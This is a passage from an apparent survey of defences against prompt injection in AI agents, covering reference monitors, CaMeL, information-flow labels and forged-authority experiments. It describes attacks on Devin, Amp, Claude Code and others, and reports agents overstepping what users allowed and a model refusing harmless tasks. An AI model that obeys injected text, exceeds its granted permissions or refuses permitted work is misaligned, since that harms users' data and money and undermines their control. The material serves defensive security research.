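The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system's security guarantees to hold. Here it includes the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor, which checks every requested action against the policy before the action happens. The model and most tools are outside it. When an agent tries to send an email, the monitor checks the recipient against the policy and allows or refuses the call, regardless of how the model produced the request.

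An untrusted component must not be able to alter the trusted ones. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, broke this rule because it could edit its own settings file. Injected text told it to add the attacker's commands to the list of commands it could run without asking the user.

Least privilege means that a component gets only the access its task requires. The coding agent Devin had a tool for putting a test server on the public internet, and the tool could expose any port on the machine. A malicious web page got Devin to start a server containing its whole file system and then publish it, although testing a website doesn't require exposing the whole file system.

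Complete mediation requires every request to pass the monitor, whatever route it takes. An attack called Terminal DiLLMa used a route that developers had overlooked. Some command-line tools printed a model's answer straight into the user's terminal without checking for invisible character sequences that terminals interpret as commands. A model following injected instructions could use these sequences to change the user's clipboard or send data out.

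Secure information flow limits where information may go after a component has legitimately obtained it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, may have good reason to read a file of access keys. In one attack, a prompt hidden in a code file instructed it to read such a file and put the contents into an address for `ping`, a command that tests whether a server responds. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but `ping` was not one of them.

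The paper also lists human error as a design problem, since users misread permission prompts and administrators write policies that are too loose.

### Eleven attacks, judged afterwards

The researchers reviewed eleven published attacks and judged which principles each had violated. They found that all eleven violated secure information flow. The last column of the table lists the other violations they identified.

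| Attack | What the attacker got the agent to do | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot (2024, before EchoLeak) | Hide private data in a link for the user to click | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | Publish its file system | Least privilege |
| Devin, secret leaks | Send secrets to an outside server | Least privilege |
| Cursor AgentFlayer | Leak credentials after reading a support ticket | Least privilege |
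| Claude Code | Leak keys through `ping` | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | Paste a hidden command into a terminal | Least privilege, human error |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copy personal data from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Human error |
| ChatGPT memory (SpAIware) | Store an instruction that leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | Rewrite its own settings | Tamper resistance |
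| DeepSeek | Run a script that took over the user's account | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Print control sequences into the terminal | Complete mediation |

This is a retrospective judgement, and other experts might fill in the table differently. The paper's text doesn't fully match its table. The discussion of SpAIware adds a violation of least privilege that the table leaves out, and the discussion of the Cursor attack adds two more principles. The perfect score for information flow is also less informative than it seems, because the researchers count an agent's obedience to outside text as a bad flow, which every successful injection involves. The attacks aren't a random sample either, since Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote the paper, published ten of the eleven.

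Nobody rebuilt these products with the missing controls and ran the attacks again. Some of the proposed fixes look incomplete. For Devin, the paper suggests limiting the port tool to a safe range, but an agent that can start its own server might start it on a permitted port. For Copilot, the paper acknowledges that nobody can list every safe web address. The exercise shows that well-known products lacked familiar controls, but the claim that those controls would prevent a large share of attacks remains a prediction.

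### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A monitor works better if the agent's design gives hostile text few decisions to influence. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs that follow one rule: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while agents and their defences both depend on current language models, so each design rules out some tasks.

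The most restrictive design is the action selector, in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service bot built this way can send a customer a link to their last order, but nothing written in the order can influence the bot.

Context minimisation deals with hostile text from the user. A customer might ask a car dealer's bot for a quote and slip in an instruction to offer a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query, and the system deletes the message before the model writes its reply.

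In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each document and returns something too simple to contain an instruction. For example, if the task is to collect this month's invoices, each model returns only whether its file is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file included, but they could have done that by sending a fake invoice.

Plan-then-execute is more permissive. The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, so injected text can't add a call, though it can change the arguments of a planned one. In the dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between the two models, so the privileged model can use an address from a document without seeing the address.

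In the sixth design, code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a complete program. The main example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

### How CaMeL runs a task

Take a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use this request as an example, and a program for it could look like this:

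```
entries = read_calendar("today")
schedule = ask_quarantined_model("Set these out as a short list", entries)
send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=schedule)
```

The privileged model writes the program from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before anything reads the calendar. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. The first line stores the calendar entries, and the interpreter records where they came from. On the second line, the quarantined model formats the entries, and its output inherits that record. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the recorded sources of the text and the address against the policy. The address was already in the program, so no calendar entry can have changed it. If the policy lets John Doe see the user's calendar, the interpreter sends the email.

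A stranger might send a calendar invitation that tells the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. The privileged model never reads the invitation. The quarantined model reads it and may well follow the instruction, but it can only return text. The program has no line that opens the mailbox and only one that sends anything. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that the agent can make only the tool calls provided for in a plan based on trusted input. Untrusted data may determine which of the plan's branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

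The policy matters more when the program has to take an address from an untrusted document. An injection could then supply the attacker's address without altering the program. The interpreter records that the address came from the document, and a suitable policy would block private data from being sent to that address.

### Teams of agents

Many products now divide work among several agents, with one orchestrator giving tasks to specialists. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed that a team can be insecure even when every agent runs CaMeL. They asked a team to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants, and planted in the applicant database an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

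The database agent and the orchestrator both kept the planted text away from their planners, as designed. The orchestrator's program then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats requests from the orchestrator as trusted instructions from its user. The notification agent's planner read the planted text and wrote a program that messaged Julie and emailed the outsider.

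The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any team with at least one untrusted data source is vulnerable to it. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction that the receiving planner reads and a set of values that it can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

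To measure the effect, they divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting. They measured usefulness on 97 tasks without attacks. Each cell below gives the results without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with multi-CaMeL, in that order.

| Model | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0% / 0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
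| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0% / 0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |

For the two models that attackers hijacked often, CaMeL stopped almost all attacks and multi-CaMeL stopped the rest, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, so CaMeL had nothing to prevent on this benchmark, and it lowered the model's usefulness by 13 percentage points. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model and attackers in large contests have broken every leading model tested. This is their main disagreement with those who rely on training. For a strong model, CaMeL's extra value is protection against attacks that aren't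 in the benchmark, so the benchmark can't measure it.

### What the isolation costs

Most of the failed tasks failed because the planner commits to a program before it sees any data. In some tasks, the need for another step becomes clear only halfway through, when an ordinary agent would take that step. The planner also has to know each tool's output format in advance, so the researchers had to add it to every tool description.

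Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the performance loss from CaMeL to shrink as models get better at planning, but their results support this only weakly. Fable 5's figures are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test. On the tasks it didn't refuse, CaMeL lowered its completion rate from 91% to 84%. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5 lost 21 points with CaMeL in each agent, while the older GPT-4.1 lost 17. The researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies, so these figures measure only the effect of the fixed plan.

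*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the single-agent version, CaMeL, eliminates nearly all of AgentDojo's injection attacks while keeping task performance comparable. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this type reduce task performance by up to 30% on the same benchmark.

Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking are a harder case, because the planner can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for what might happen, such as a cookie notice appearing or a click failing. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation, the isolated agent completed 28%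 on the first attempt, and 57% when it had five attempts and someone picked the one that worked. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, and a variant that consulted the planner again after every step used 29.6 times as many.

Garby and colleagues, cited by Peters-Gill and colleagues, found that the interpreter can miss indirect influence. For example, a program might set a value to "no" and change it to "yes" only if a stranger's email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the line that changes the value never runs, and the interpreter still treats "no" as trusted even though the stranger's email determined it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes replacing the interpreter's restricted Python with a language built for security, which might let software check for such influence before a program runs.

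### Calculating with labels

CaMeL's record-keeping is a form of information-flow control, which labels data by source or sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go. Microsoft researchers built an agent called FIDES around the technique. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants the agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager.

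Each item can carry a label with two parts. One is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the other is the set of people who may read the item. Say the agent reads an internal report that the user (*u*), the manager (*m*) and a colleague (*c*) may see, and an email from a supplier (*s*) that the user, the manager and the supplier may see. The label of a summary based on both is

$$(T, \{u, m, c\}) \sqcup (U, \{u, m, s\}) = (U, \{u, m\})$$

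The operator ⊔ combines two labels by taking the more restrictive value for each part. If either source is untrusted, so is the result, and only people who may read both sources may read it.

Kolluri and colleagues use two rules for tool calls. The first allows a call if the agent decided on it while the model's prompt contained nothing untrusted. The second allows the agent to send data if every recipient is in the data's set of readers. A call that sends data needs to satisfy only one of them. Sending the summary to the manager satisfies only the second rule, so the monitor allows it. If the supplier's email contains an instruction to send the summary to an outside address, that call satisfies neither rule, and the monitor blocks it however persuasive the email is. A consequential action that doesn't send data, such as deleting a file, must satisfy the first rule.

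### How labels spread

Conventional software can label each variable separately, but a language model combines everything in its prompt. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the prompt influenced a given sentence, so the only safe assumption is that all of them did.

If the same agent now opens a personnel file that only the user and the HR department (*h*) may read, the label of everything it writes afterwards becomes

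$$(U, \{u, m\}) \sqcup (T, \{u, h\}) = (U, \{u\})$$

The agent can no longer send the manager anything, not even a meeting time unrelated to the personnel file. After a long session, almost every output is labeled untrusted and readable only by the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, which defeats the purpose of having labels.

FIDES delays the problem by storing restricted tool results in variables that the planning model can't see. The planning model can ask a quarantined model about them, but the answers must fit a fixed format, such as yes or no. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but attacks got through without the policy checks. With the policies on, FIDES completed more tasks than a basic planner, 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

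Hidden variables don't help when the next action depends on what the text says. If a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, the planner has to read the list to know what to do, and from then on its context is untrusted.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three research directions for more precise labels in such cases. The first is a graded label that estimates how much information an output carries about each source, whereas current labels record only that the source was present. Someone would have to choose how much influence is acceptable, and an attacker could try to stay below that level. The second is a causal test, which removes or alters one source, runs the model again and checks whether it chooses a different action. This requires extra runs and could miss an instruction planted in two documents, since removing only one would leave the action unchanged.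 The third is to trace influence through the model's internal workings.

### Authorised exceptions

The older remedy is to let someone with authority make an exception. Declassification permits the release of particular confidential information, and endorsement lets the system treat particular untrusted data as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues built endorsement into PRUDENTIA, an agent that runs on top of FIDES and has access to the policies it must satisfy. In their example, an email contains ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. The user can endorse the email once before the agent reads it, instead of approving ten actions separately. PRUDENTIA omits declassification because whether a release is appropriate usually depends on the situation, which a user can judge better one action at a time.

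They also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to information-flow control. Those studies required the protected agent to work without any human help, and compared it with an unprotected agent that would need a person to approve its risky actions in practice. Their alternative measure is the share of *n* tasks that an agent completes with no more than *k* human interventions:

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : \text{task } i \text{ succeeds and } v_i \le k\,\}\bigr|$$

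Here *v*ᵢ is the number of tool calls in task *i* that break the policy and so need a person's approval. With *k* at zero, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more of AgentDojo's tasks than FIDES. It also reduced total interventions by a factor of up to 1.9.

This is a useful correction, because agents without such controls do burden users with approval requests. But the researchers counted interventions on tasks without attacks and assumed that the person would approve each one. They did not test whether people can spot a bad email before endorsing it. Endorsement makes that mistake more harmful, because one wrong click gives the attacker's text authority over all ten actions. A digital signature would only partly help, because it proves who wrote a document, not that its contents are safe.

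### What the guarantees leave out

Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the contents of a permitted action. In the schedule example, text in the calendar can still change the email that John Doe receives. Planted facts, such as the wrong account number mentioned earlier, also get into permitted actions.

An attacker can also use false data to control which branch of the plan the agent follows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They hid a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so it clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code caught only some versions of the attack. A second model asked to check the click couldn't reliably catch fake notices without also flagging real ones. A policy on tool calls is hard to apply here because the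 same click call might close a notice or confirm a purchase.

The guarantees also assume that the monitor covers every route out of the system. It did not in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face by way of a shared package service. The guarantees further assume that the policy is right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a good case for explicit policies, because people can read them, software can analyse them, and tightening one never permits something it used to forbid. But a policy can have all these advantages and still not match what the user wants. Users state what they want in ordinary language, often incompletely, and turning that into a correct policy is an unsolved problem. A rule against sharing sensitive data, for example, needs a definition of "sensitive" that the monitor can apply. If an administrator settles for a simpler rule that allows email to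 anyone inside the company, an injected agent can send the personnel file to the whole office without breaking the rule.

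## The case that injection is a failure of judgement

Suppose an assistant that handles a department's expenses receives an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) uses this case to argue that the usual description of injection, as instructions hidden in data, misses the problem. The remark about approval is a factual claim rather than an instruction, and the right action depends on whether it is true. A system that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have to judge whether the claim is true.

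Designers could instead stop any outside text from influencing the decision, but the assistant would then ignore genuine approvals as well as forged ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such cases to become more common as agents take on longer tasks, because other people send approvals and cancellations while the work is under way. In their view, an injection succeeds when it misleads the agent about the setting it is acting in.

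### Contextual integrity

They take their account of appropriateness from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. A patient may share a diagnosis with a doctor, for example, but the doctor breaks a norm by passing it to the patient's employer. The theory describes each flow with five parameters, and the refund email has a value for each.

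| Parameter | What it identifies | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request | The employee named in the email, or someone using that name |
| Receiver | Who gets the result of the action | The owner of the account that the refund goes to |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | The department, whose money it is |
| Information type | What data or action the request is for | A payment |
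| Transmission principle | The authority or condition that permits the flow | The department head's approval |

The assistant should pay if the employee is real and the head approved the trip, but the same payment is fraud if only the last row changes, so that nobody approved anything. The original theory covers disclosure. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend it to actions by treating each action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects.

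Under Nissenbaum's theory, people can also question an established norm by asking whose interests an information flow serves and whether it suits the setting's purposes. An agent therefore has to get the facts right and then decide whether the action is legitimate. An attacker can interfere with either step, by forging an approval or by persuading the agent to pay without one.

The theory is harder to apply to agents than the refund example suggests. A company's expense rules set out who may approve a refund, but few offices have a rule on whether an assistant may tell a client that its user is off sick. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a single instruction can lead an agent to act across several services, so it may be impossible to identify the relevant norms in advance. Scholars disagree about whether to revise the theory for agents, supplement it or replace it.

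### Emails that differ in one clause

To test whether current defences handle such cases, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in only one clause. In one version the clause claims that somebody has already authorised the recipient's assistant to act, and in the other it is neutral, for example saying that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains the phrases typical of ordinary injections.

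They first ran two of Meta's injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random email with the claim than to a random email without it. The classifiers' AUROCs were 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would give 0.5.

These classifiers look for injected commands, which the researchers kept out of the emails, so the result shows a gap in existing products. A classifier trained on these pairs might well learn to spot claims of authorisation. It still could not tell a true claim from a false one from the email alone, because the wording can be identical.

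The researchers then gave the emails to an assistant that could send email. In the restrictive request, the user asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should never have sent anything. In the permissive request, the user asked it to reply where needed. The researchers compared LLaMA-3.3-70B with SecAlign-70B, the same model after training to prefer answers that ignore injected requests. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

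| Model | Restrictive, neutral email | Restrictive, claimed authority | Permissive, neutral email | Permissive, claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The training that had protected the model on AgentDojo made it more likely to send email its user had not asked for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the model may have learned to resist only the typical form of an injection. They also suggest that its training may have rested on the assumption that outside text should never lead to action, which conflicts with a system prompt that permits some actions. They did not test either explanation.

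The false claim of authority, which the pairs were built to isolate, raised the send rate by only about four percentage points for LLaMA and three for SecAlign, so most of the unwanted emails would have gone out without it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of models overstepping a user's request than of models believing a forged approval. The system prompt may also have encouraged the overstepping. Its instructions were to send mail directly whenever appropriate, without asking the user first, and they listed common communication norms among the things that make sending appropriate, so an assistant that acknowledged a supplier's contract was arguably following them.

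SecAlign-70B also did worse at reporting attacks. The researchers asked both models to summarise emails containing 4,300 injections written for a public contest, and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent any mail, but LLaMA flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign-70B flagged 54.6%. An organisation that relied on SecAlign-70B would be less likely to learn that it was under attack.

### An attacker that revises its claims

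Forged approvals worked much more often once the attacker could revise them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both the attacker and the email assistant under attack. For each of 150 scenarios with a restrictive request, the attacker had three separate runs of up to 15 emails. It knew the assistant's system prompt and received feedback from a third model after every attempt. The original emails succeeded 0.67% of the time. The attacker's emails succeeded in 96.7% of cases, and the first one was enough in 61.4%.

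Most of the successful emails made the approval appear to come from the user rather than from the person who wrote the email. In the theory's terms, the attacker falsified the sender and the transmission principle. In one scenario, the assistant identified the original email as an injection but treated the forged permission in the revised version as the user's own. The best emails also worked on other models without further changes, with success rates of 63.3% for GPT-5.4, 89.3% for GPT-5.2 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

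This is good evidence that a model's ability to recognise crude attacks is a poor predictor of how it handles plausible ones. It is weaker evidence about serious harm, because an attack counted as successful if the assistant sent any email, and the published examples are mostly routine confirmations. An unauthorised confirmation can still commit the user to something, but the test doesn't show that an outsider could obtain confidential files at the same rate. The assistant was also told not to check with the user, which removed the most obvious safeguard.

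In a second version, the attacker could argue that sending was right but could not invent permission. These attacks rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, but the attacking model often broke the rule by claiming that the user had agreed, so the researchers treat this result as exploratory. The researchers have shown that false facts can mislead an agent, but they have not shown how far persuasion alone can.

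### Permission that spreads to other requests

Agents also overstepped when nobody was attacking them. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's message contained two requests. The user had authorised the first, such as updating a tracker, but not the second, which was to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe this as permission for one flow leaking into another. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

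In another experiment, with 300 conversations, the user let the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, who later asked for something outside that permission. With no earlier exchanges, Sonnet 4.6 carried out the extra request 29.9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After the agent had handled between one and ten permitted requests, those rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. Agents carried out more than 90% of permitted requests with or without earlier exchanges, so they had not become reluctant to act in general. The researchers warn that an attacker who can shape the early exchanges might use them to widen the agent's idea of what it may do.

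Some of these failures are debatable. In one published example, the user tells the agent that it can "make or update tasks" when a colleague asks. The researchers count raising a task's priority at the colleague's request as a violation, though many users would call that an update. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) identifies this as a general difficulty with permission given in ordinary language. The effect of one clear sentence about external messages suggests that vague permission caused much of the leakage. A reference monitor could also enforce a restriction that clear, and the restriction would then hold for GPT-5.2 as well.

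### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. Whether an action is appropriate can depend on facts the agent learns from other people, such as the department head's approval. An attacker can falsely assert such a fact, so that the agent sees exactly what it would see if the fact were true. Because the agent can base its decision only on what it sees, it must treat the forged request and the genuine one alike, and it will be wrong about one of them.

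They make the same argument about reasons for acting. An email might say that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today. Confirming serves the user if the claim is true, but an attacker could invent the same claim to manipulate the agent.

An appendix to the paper turns this into a short proof. Let *w*⁺ be a situation in which action *a* is appropriate, and *w*⁻ one in which an attacker has made it look appropriate. *O*(*w*) is everything the agent observes in situation *w*, including the results of any checks, and π(*o*, *a*) is the probability that it carries out *a* after observing *o*. If *O*(*w*⁺) and *O*(*w*⁻) are the same, then that probability has the same value *p* in both situations, and

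$$\underbrace{\pi(O(w^-),a)}_{\text{acts on the forgery}} + \underbrace{1-\pi(O(w^+),a)}_{\text{blocks the genuine request}} = p + (1-p) = 1$$

An agent that pays 30% of such refunds at random will pay 30% of the forged ones and refuse 70% of the genuine ones. Changing the percentage cannot bring both error rates below one half.

The proof is valid, but it applies only if an agent will meet two situations that it can't tell apart. According to the appendix, the theorem does not show that such a pair exists in every deployment, and further verification can remove it. Suppose the company records approvals in a finance system that only department heads can write to, and the assistant looks up each refund there. Only a genuine request would have an entry, so the assistant could tell it from a forged one and the theorem would no longer apply. A signed approval from the department head, stating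 the amount and the account, would have the same effect. A signature on the refund email would not, since it proves only who wrote the email.

Many of the forgeries in the red-team experiment could have been checked in a similar way, but the assistant had no tool for checking anything. If an email attributes a message to the user, an assistant could look for that message in the user's sent mail, which an outsider can't normally alter.

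Asking the user works when the user knows the answer. Users know what permission they have given, but may have to ask the department head about the refund. Each question also uses up time the agent was meant to save. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that signatures, records and questions can each resolve some cases, and they limit their conclusion to fully autonomous agents. But they argue that attackers can invent unlimited circumstances, while each kind of check covers only some of them. This is plausible, since no database records whether a client is really about to leave. However, it is a prediction about how people will deploy agents, and the "always" in the paper's title depends on it.

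The proof also applies to every way of deciding, so an agent with good judgement faces the same trade-off as a crude rule with the same evidence. Better judgement helps when the evidence contains a clue that a weaker model would miss, such as a trip date that doesn't match the calendar, or when it leads the agent to look for more evidence. Rules can require more evidence too. "Never pay because of an approval mentioned in an email" blocks genuine refunds, and "pay if the email mentions an approval" allows fraudulent ones. "Pay only if the finance system holds an approval for this amount and this account" is also a fixed rule, but it avoids both errors as long as the records are complete and correct. The argument therefore counts against any system, model or rule, that decides only from what a stranger can write.

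The two errors in this trade-off can differ in seriousness. Blocking a genuine refund usually causes a delay and a complaint, while paying a forged one may lose the company money it never recovers. A company can reasonably refuse all unverified payments while letting its assistant confirm unverified lunch invitations.

### Policies and firewalls based on context

Researchers have tried to build systems that take account of context without letting an attacker shape the judgement. Conseca, the system Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) present in *Contextual Agent Security*, uses a language model to write a new policy for each request. The model is given the request and information the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's contacts and file names, but no email contents. Ordinary software then enforces the policy. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy allowed messages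 only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject, and it prohibited deletion.

On 20 office tasks, an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Pro completed an average of 14.0 with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. With a fixed policy that prohibited every change, it completed none. The researchers also planted an email asking for certain messages to be forwarded. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, in which case forwarding was appropriate. The tests were small and used tasks the researchers had invented.

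Conseca's policy writer never reads emails, which keeps it safe from hostile ones but also means it can't predict actions that depend on what an email contains. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks the agent to do whatever their manager's email requests. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a defence for such tasks that audits the agent's decision just before an action that would change something, then releases or blocks the action. If the audit relies on the same unverified email as the agent, it faces the same trade-off.

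Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, designed two filters for assistants that negotiate with other companies' agents. The incoming filter uses a language model to turn each message into a fixed set of fields, such as room type and price per night, with no field for urgency or flattery. Ordinary software then discards any value the format doesn't allow and replaces free text, such as hotel names, with neutral labels. Before the assistant sees any personal data, the outgoing filter reduces it to the detail that kind of task requires, for example by replacing a home address with a region.

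The researchers tested the filters on 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to extract private data from 84.7% to 10.2%, and of attempts to manipulate the assistant's actions from 60.4% to 3.4%. On the travel tasks, the incoming filter alone reduced successful manipulation from 55.3% to 1.1%. GPT-5's travel plans were rated slightly better with both filters than without. The results may somewhat overstate the filters' effectiveness, because the model that wrote the filters' rules had studied a sample of attacks from the same benchmark.

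Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that this works only where designers can list in advance what a message may contain, which rules out a general web assistant. A fixed format also doesn't stop false claims that fit it. For example, a filter on incoming expense requests would reduce the refund email to an amount, an account and a field indicating that the head has approved. This would remove any pressure to pay quickly but keep the false approval.

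### Whether judgement should authorise actions

The systems researchers accept much of this diagnosis. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that agents often need to follow instructions they find during a task, and that the right restrictions depend on context. It still argues that models should interpret and plan but not authorise protected actions, because a reference monitor has to be predictable and nobody can specify precisely which actions a language model will allow after which sequence of events.

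The paper's alternative to ignoring new instructions is to limit what they can do. Browsers run code from other sites inside a page, but can confine it to a frame with few permissions. An agent might likewise follow a stranger's instructions for using software without letting those instructions authorize access to the user's files. The researchers note that agents currently lack both a reliable way to establish where an instruction came from and a dependable equivalent of the frame.

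An experiment on cooperating agents gives some support for keeping the two roles apart. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) had agents prepare briefs with help from other services, one of which tried to get the brief released without the user's approval. When that service appealed to an earlier, narrower agreement, the share of agents that requested the release rose from 43.3% to 96.7%. All of them still handled the evidence correctly, so their mistake was about what they were allowed to do.

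In a separate comparison, 47.5% of the agents given no extra help made unauthorised requests. Showing agents where each report came from raised this to 76.25%. Telling them to check evidence and permission, and giving them trusted results on which claims the records supported, lowered it to 15%. Better judgement therefore prevented most, but not all, of these requests. A separate gateway enforced the user's permissions throughout. Boots used one small model, Qwen3-4B, and two fictional tasks, so larger models may behave differently.

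*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes dividing actions by risk. An agent could carry out low-risk actions by itself, but would need a person's confirmation for medium-risk ones and independent verification for high-risk ones. If the origin of an instruction is unclear, the system should refuse. This amounts to deliberately putting security first and accepting that some genuine requests will fail. The work is a perspective paper and includes no experiments on how many genuine requests would fail.

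Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also recommend that a system outside the model verify claims while the model reasons about context, so the two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They still have to settle which actions need independent authorisation. Refunds are an easy case, because companies already keep records of who approved what. Routine replies, which the red-team attacker obtained, are harder because few organisations record who may send them, and an assistant that needed separate permission for each one would save its user little work.

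## Whether a model can keep instructions and data apart

Checking a refund claim takes knowledge of the world, which seems much more to ask of a model than not obeying a sentence it was only asked to summarise. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) tested the simpler task in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, using a simulated email client built on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. They told it to summarise the mail and never to act on requests in it. One email, about a team event, asked for a quick confirmation, and the client sent one. The email contained no attack, so the failure was purely in separating instructions from data.

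### A definition and a score

The researchers found no agreed way to measure this property, so they defined one. They treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, whose output is a probability distribution over answers. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a short extra request *x*, called the probe. Run the model once with the probe in the data and once with the probe in the instructions. The separation score is the average difference between the two results:

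$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\;\mathcal{D}\bigl(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\bigr)$$

Here *p* is the distribution of test cases, and 𝒟 measures how much two distributions of answers differ. A model that simply joined its two inputs would give the same answers either way and score zero.

Nobody can compute this directly, because a model has too many possible answers. The practical version checks the model's answer for a single word, called the witness. In one test case, the task is to classify the sentiment of a remark about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The witness is "murder", which a sentiment analysis of that remark would be unlikely to contain. GPT-3.5 replied "neutral" and passed. GPT-4 failed because it classified the sentiment and also answered the question about crows.

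The empirical separation score is the share of probes that a model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, counting only probes that it answers when they are in the instructions. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 probes in the instructions, and 600 of those 800 in the data as well. Its separation score is 200/800, or 25%. Its utility score, the share of all probes that it answers in the instructions, is 80%.

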